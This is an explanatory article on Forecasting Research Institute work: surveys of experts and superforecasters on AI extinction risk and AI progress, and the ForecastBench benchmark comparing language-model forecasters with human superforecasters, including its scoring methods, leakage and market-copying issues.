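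These conditional forecasts may not be reliable. In a ten-minute version of one question, the concerned group's median rose to 37% when they assumed that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After an hour's thought on a similar question, their answer was 17%, lower than their starting forecast. People also misjudged what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not have much effect, but several then lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI during the study.

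### Facts and worldviews

Some disagreements are about facts that will soon be known. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case, in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, so in 2030 they should agree almost completely.

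The real participants were rarely like this. As the 10% example shows, a consistent forecaster cannot expect to become more or less worried on average. If two people give the same probability to a "yes", and the more worried one stays more worried either way, they should expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they give different probabilities to its answers and roughly agree on what each answer would mean. FRI found few questions that met both conditions.

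The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as evidence that people had managed to control AI. Better forecasts of growth wouldn't help much until people agreed on what such growth meant for the risk.

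The groups also disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence. The most useful question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic gave no weight to alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of good evidence, rather than trying to follow the crowd.

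In the comments on FRI's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. A second reader, who largely accepted this explanation, replied that long, complicated predictions about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. Both may be right, but only the second reader's point bears on who is correct. Its strength depends on whether short-run accuracy carries over to forecasts for 2100, which is still unproven.

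### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer to agreement when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
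| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the total risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The sceptics' figures don't add up to 100% because each is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

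Much of the agreement comes from including disasters that humanity would survive. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline to 3023 closes most of the remaining gap.

The groups also disagree about how quickly AI will gain power. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Some sceptics argued that the last few tasks would be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag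 behind mental ones. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the 2025 journal article, adds a second study. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates. The groups differed less as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, where both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes at 30% to 40%. This agreement may not help much in deciding how urgently to act, because a danger concentrated in the next few decades calls for immediate precautions, while one spread over centuries leaves more time to learn.

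### Conditional trees

FRI also looked for better questions by interviewing people one at a time. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report on which Jacobs is eighth of nine authors, it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or assuming that an earlier event in the chain had happened. Linking the events produces a branching diagram with a new risk estimate at the end of each branch.

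The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their views. The team then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness on average, compared with 0.28% for the best website question.

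Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others. One asks whether AI systems will have taken over administrative decisions in a harmful way, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voters out of a national election. Superforecasters were more interested in questions like this than in whether researchers had solved alignment, which mattered more to the experts. The adversarial collaboration found a similar division.

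The comparison with the websites was a fairly easy test, because people there choose questions that interest them and the sites don't try to find early signs of extinction. The ratings also came from just eight people, all relatively sceptical, making quick guesses about how they would react to events decades away. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether forecasters change their minds as predicted once the answers start arriving in 2030. They admit that the method took a lot of work, and suggest shorter interviews or help from language models.

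### Tracking expert opinion with LEAP

FRI's three-year panel, LEAP, surveys a larger group of experts, 339 when Murphy and colleagues presented it, and compares them with superforecasters and members of the public. Repeating the surveys lets FRI see how opinions change and who turns out to be right.

In one of the panel's first headline results, FRI reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the question had asked what panelists would later say about the progress that had occurred, which can give a very different number. Someone certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. FRI corrected its description of the result. The 23% isn't the experts' probability of rapid progress, though it may still be some evidence of what they expect.

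The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI's effect on research and on technology companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One commenter noted that the jump was smaller than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them.

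This evidence is relevant to one of the questions from the adversarial collaboration, about AI's coding ability, but it wouldn't do much to settle the larger dispute. The median concerned participant put the risk at 25% if the answer to that question was "yes" and 16% if it was "no". The median sceptic put it at 0.12% either way.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to most of the other questions. Experts predicted that the world's largest data centres would have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 86. Experts expected people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the top technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and thought this would hardly change by 2040. Superforecasters expected a partial recovery to 10%. When the groups disagreed, the experts usually predicted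 faster progress.

Panelists sometimes gave similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Some saw the high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without companies having to hire more people.

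## Whether language models can forecast as well as people

Studies like these need dozens or hundreds of participants and take weeks or months. A language model can answer a thousand questions in a day, so accurate models would save much of that time and labor, but their accuracy is hard to measure.

ForecastBench, a benchmark described in a paper Jacobs co-wrote, tests language models only on events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In the paper, Karger and colleagues give several reasons for distrusting the more obvious test, which is to ask about past events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model's stated cut-off date may be wrong, later rounds of training can add newer facts, and each new generation of models makes the old questions useless.

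### How ForecastBench works

FRI's software keeps a bank of questions from nine sources and updates it every night. "Market" questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from four sites where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated records of things like armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. The software writes these by filling in a template, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average.

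In the original design, FRI released 1,000 questions every two weeks (later rounds have 500). Half were single questions and half were pairs, for which models had to give a probability for every combination of answers, such as a stock market record without a recession. Each dataset question had eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. Developers received the questions only 24 hours before forecasts were due, which made it impractical to have people answer them.

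Superforecasters are expensive, so the human participants answered only 200 of the single questions. FRI recruited 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in an hour, and 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts. FRI then scored each group's median answer.

FRI also scores the forecasts nightly. While a market question is open, FRI compares each forecast with the site's crowd forecast from the day before. Once the answer is known, FRI compares the forecast with the answer instead. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score.

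### The first results

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the 17 models in the first comparison are now several generations old. These are the Brier scores (lower is better) on the 200 shared questions, for deadlines up to 180 days away:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
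| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given crowd forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given crowd forecasts and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given neither | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Superforecasters were more accurate than the best model (p < 0.001, meaning a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally accurate). The best model matched the public only when it was given other people's forecasts. Seeing the crowd's forecast greatly improved Claude's score on market questions, but news articles didn't help.

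The models did even worse on the paired questions. FRI had not asked people about these, so Karger and colleagues estimated the human answers by treating the two events in each pair as unrelated. This puts the humans at a disadvantage, since a person could have allowed for a link between, for example, a recession and a falling stock market. With these questions included, superforecasters still did better, scoring 0.076 against 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o.

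### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters took part once, while new models face new questions every two weeks. Raw Brier scores can't compare them fairly, because predicting that a swimmer will keep a world record for another month is much easier than predicting a close election. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to address this. Jacobs did not co-write that update.

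*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the formula for each question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.08. One model scores 0.05 on easy questions with a difficulty of 0.03, so its adjusted score is 0.10. A second model scores 0.12 on hard questions with a difficulty of 0.14, so its adjusted score is 0.06. The second model has the worse raw score but the better adjusted score, because it did better than expected on harder questions.

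FRI measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market's forecast. Dataset questions have no market, so FRI uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This lets FRI compare forecasters who answered different questions, as long as a chain of shared questions links them. GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, but it answered some of the same questions as other models, which had questions in common with older models, and so on back to 2024. Comparisons become less reliable as the chain gets longer.

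In March 2026 FRI changed the scale again. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposed the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives a score of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The paper initially said that the index still rewards honest answers, but a reader noticed that this isn't strictly true. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would expect an index of 58% if they reported 70%, and 70% if they reported 100%. FRI accepted the correction and explained that the leaderboard's rankings were unaffected.

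Comparing scores on this index from different dates can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts hadn't changed. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) traced the fall to a rise in the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

### How the gap closed

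On the adjusted score, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) got 0.131 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) got 0.101, while the superforecasters got 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

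The October update also opened the leaderboard to outside teams, who could use any tools. One entrant, Cassi AI, built a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. In March 2026 Cassi's system and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 shared second place with a score of 0.103, still behind the superforecasters' 0.086. Kučinskas and colleagues pushed the estimated date of parity back to March 2027, or May 2027 if the straight line was drawn through the Brier Index instead. Good Judgment reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the median forecast of superforecasters on FRI's LEAP panel was 2028.

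The superforecasters were still first overall in early July 2026, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the AI company Lightning Rod. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post with no named author. The institute found no good evidence of a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi had also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, where it led by 76.6 to 75.6 as of 11 August.

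A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or just that there isn't enough data to tell them apart. By August only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these determine half of their overall score. "Likely parity" is a reasonable summary, but the results don't show that AI has surpassed the superforecasters.

### Live contests between people and AI

Metaculus, one of the forecasting sites that supplies ForecastBench's questions, runs a contest that avoids some of these problems because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in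 spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval for the spring contest, from a 4.87-point win for the professionals to a 2.37-point win for the bots.

The best individual forecasters were still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions.

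Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed FRI's July announcement in *Not So Fast*. It called the human scores a "frozen" baseline because AI systems have improved for two years while the superforecasters' answers have stayed the same. The company also thinks AI systems may be relying on the market's judgement, and says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

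Good Judgment and de Neufville both have a commercial interest in whether language models can forecast as well as people. The Metaculus contest is the best evidence against the "frozen baseline" objection, because its human participants were also forecasting in 2026. Together with ForecastBench, it is fairly strong evidence that the best AI systems roughly match skilled groups of people on short-run yes-or-no questions.

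### Leaks and copying

Some earlier claims of parity came from backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that are already over. If the system can search the web, it may find a page that reveals the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* concluded that the system it describes was indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that this result came from two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, where the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and even that small share could matter when the scores were so close. They also ran a live test, but its 64 markets were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. Official ForecastBench entries don't have the leakage problem, because developers must submit their forecasts before the events happen.

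Copying market prices is harder to prevent. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Prices on busy markets are usually good forecasts, so a model can score well by copying them. FRI therefore kept a separate "baseline" leaderboard for models that don't see prices.

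Dominus calculated that a forecaster that only repeated the market price it was shown would have scored 70.93 on market questions in August. Of 527 forecasters tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, but Cassi and the superforecasters both did better. Cassi also beat the 72.26 that a forecaster would have scored by repeating the price on the day forecasts were due, so its lead doesn't come just from copying a more recent price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

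It's less certain that Cassi can reliably beat the market. No forecaster's advantage remained statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters don't need this correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. But FRI had named Cassi because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, so some of its lead could be luck.

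Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. If so, people may still have an advantage when the market is wrong, though this evidence covers only one narrow subject.

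### The human sample

The superforecasters' 2024 results may understate their ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that an average of eight people answered each question, while its own projects usually have at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. It also says that the superforecasters did not work in teams, which is only partly right because they could discuss the questions in the second half of the study.

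The comparison favours humans in one respect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October update noted that it compares a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models, and the Metaculus contest compares teams with teams.

To address the ageing sample, FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest, with regular updates and questions chosen by decision-makers.

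### Questions the benchmark can't yet settle

Most of the questions resolved so far are short-run. FRI asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the first three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027, and the ten-year ones until 2034. Even those results won't help much in judging forecasts of extinction, because the Brier score handles very unlikely events poorly.

Language models are also weak at conditional forecasts, like the ones FRI used to look for cruxes in the AI risk debate. When FRI tested models on these about a year before Alexander's November article, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. FRI researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ, which is impossible with real elections or wars.

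AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as people have. By November 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year.
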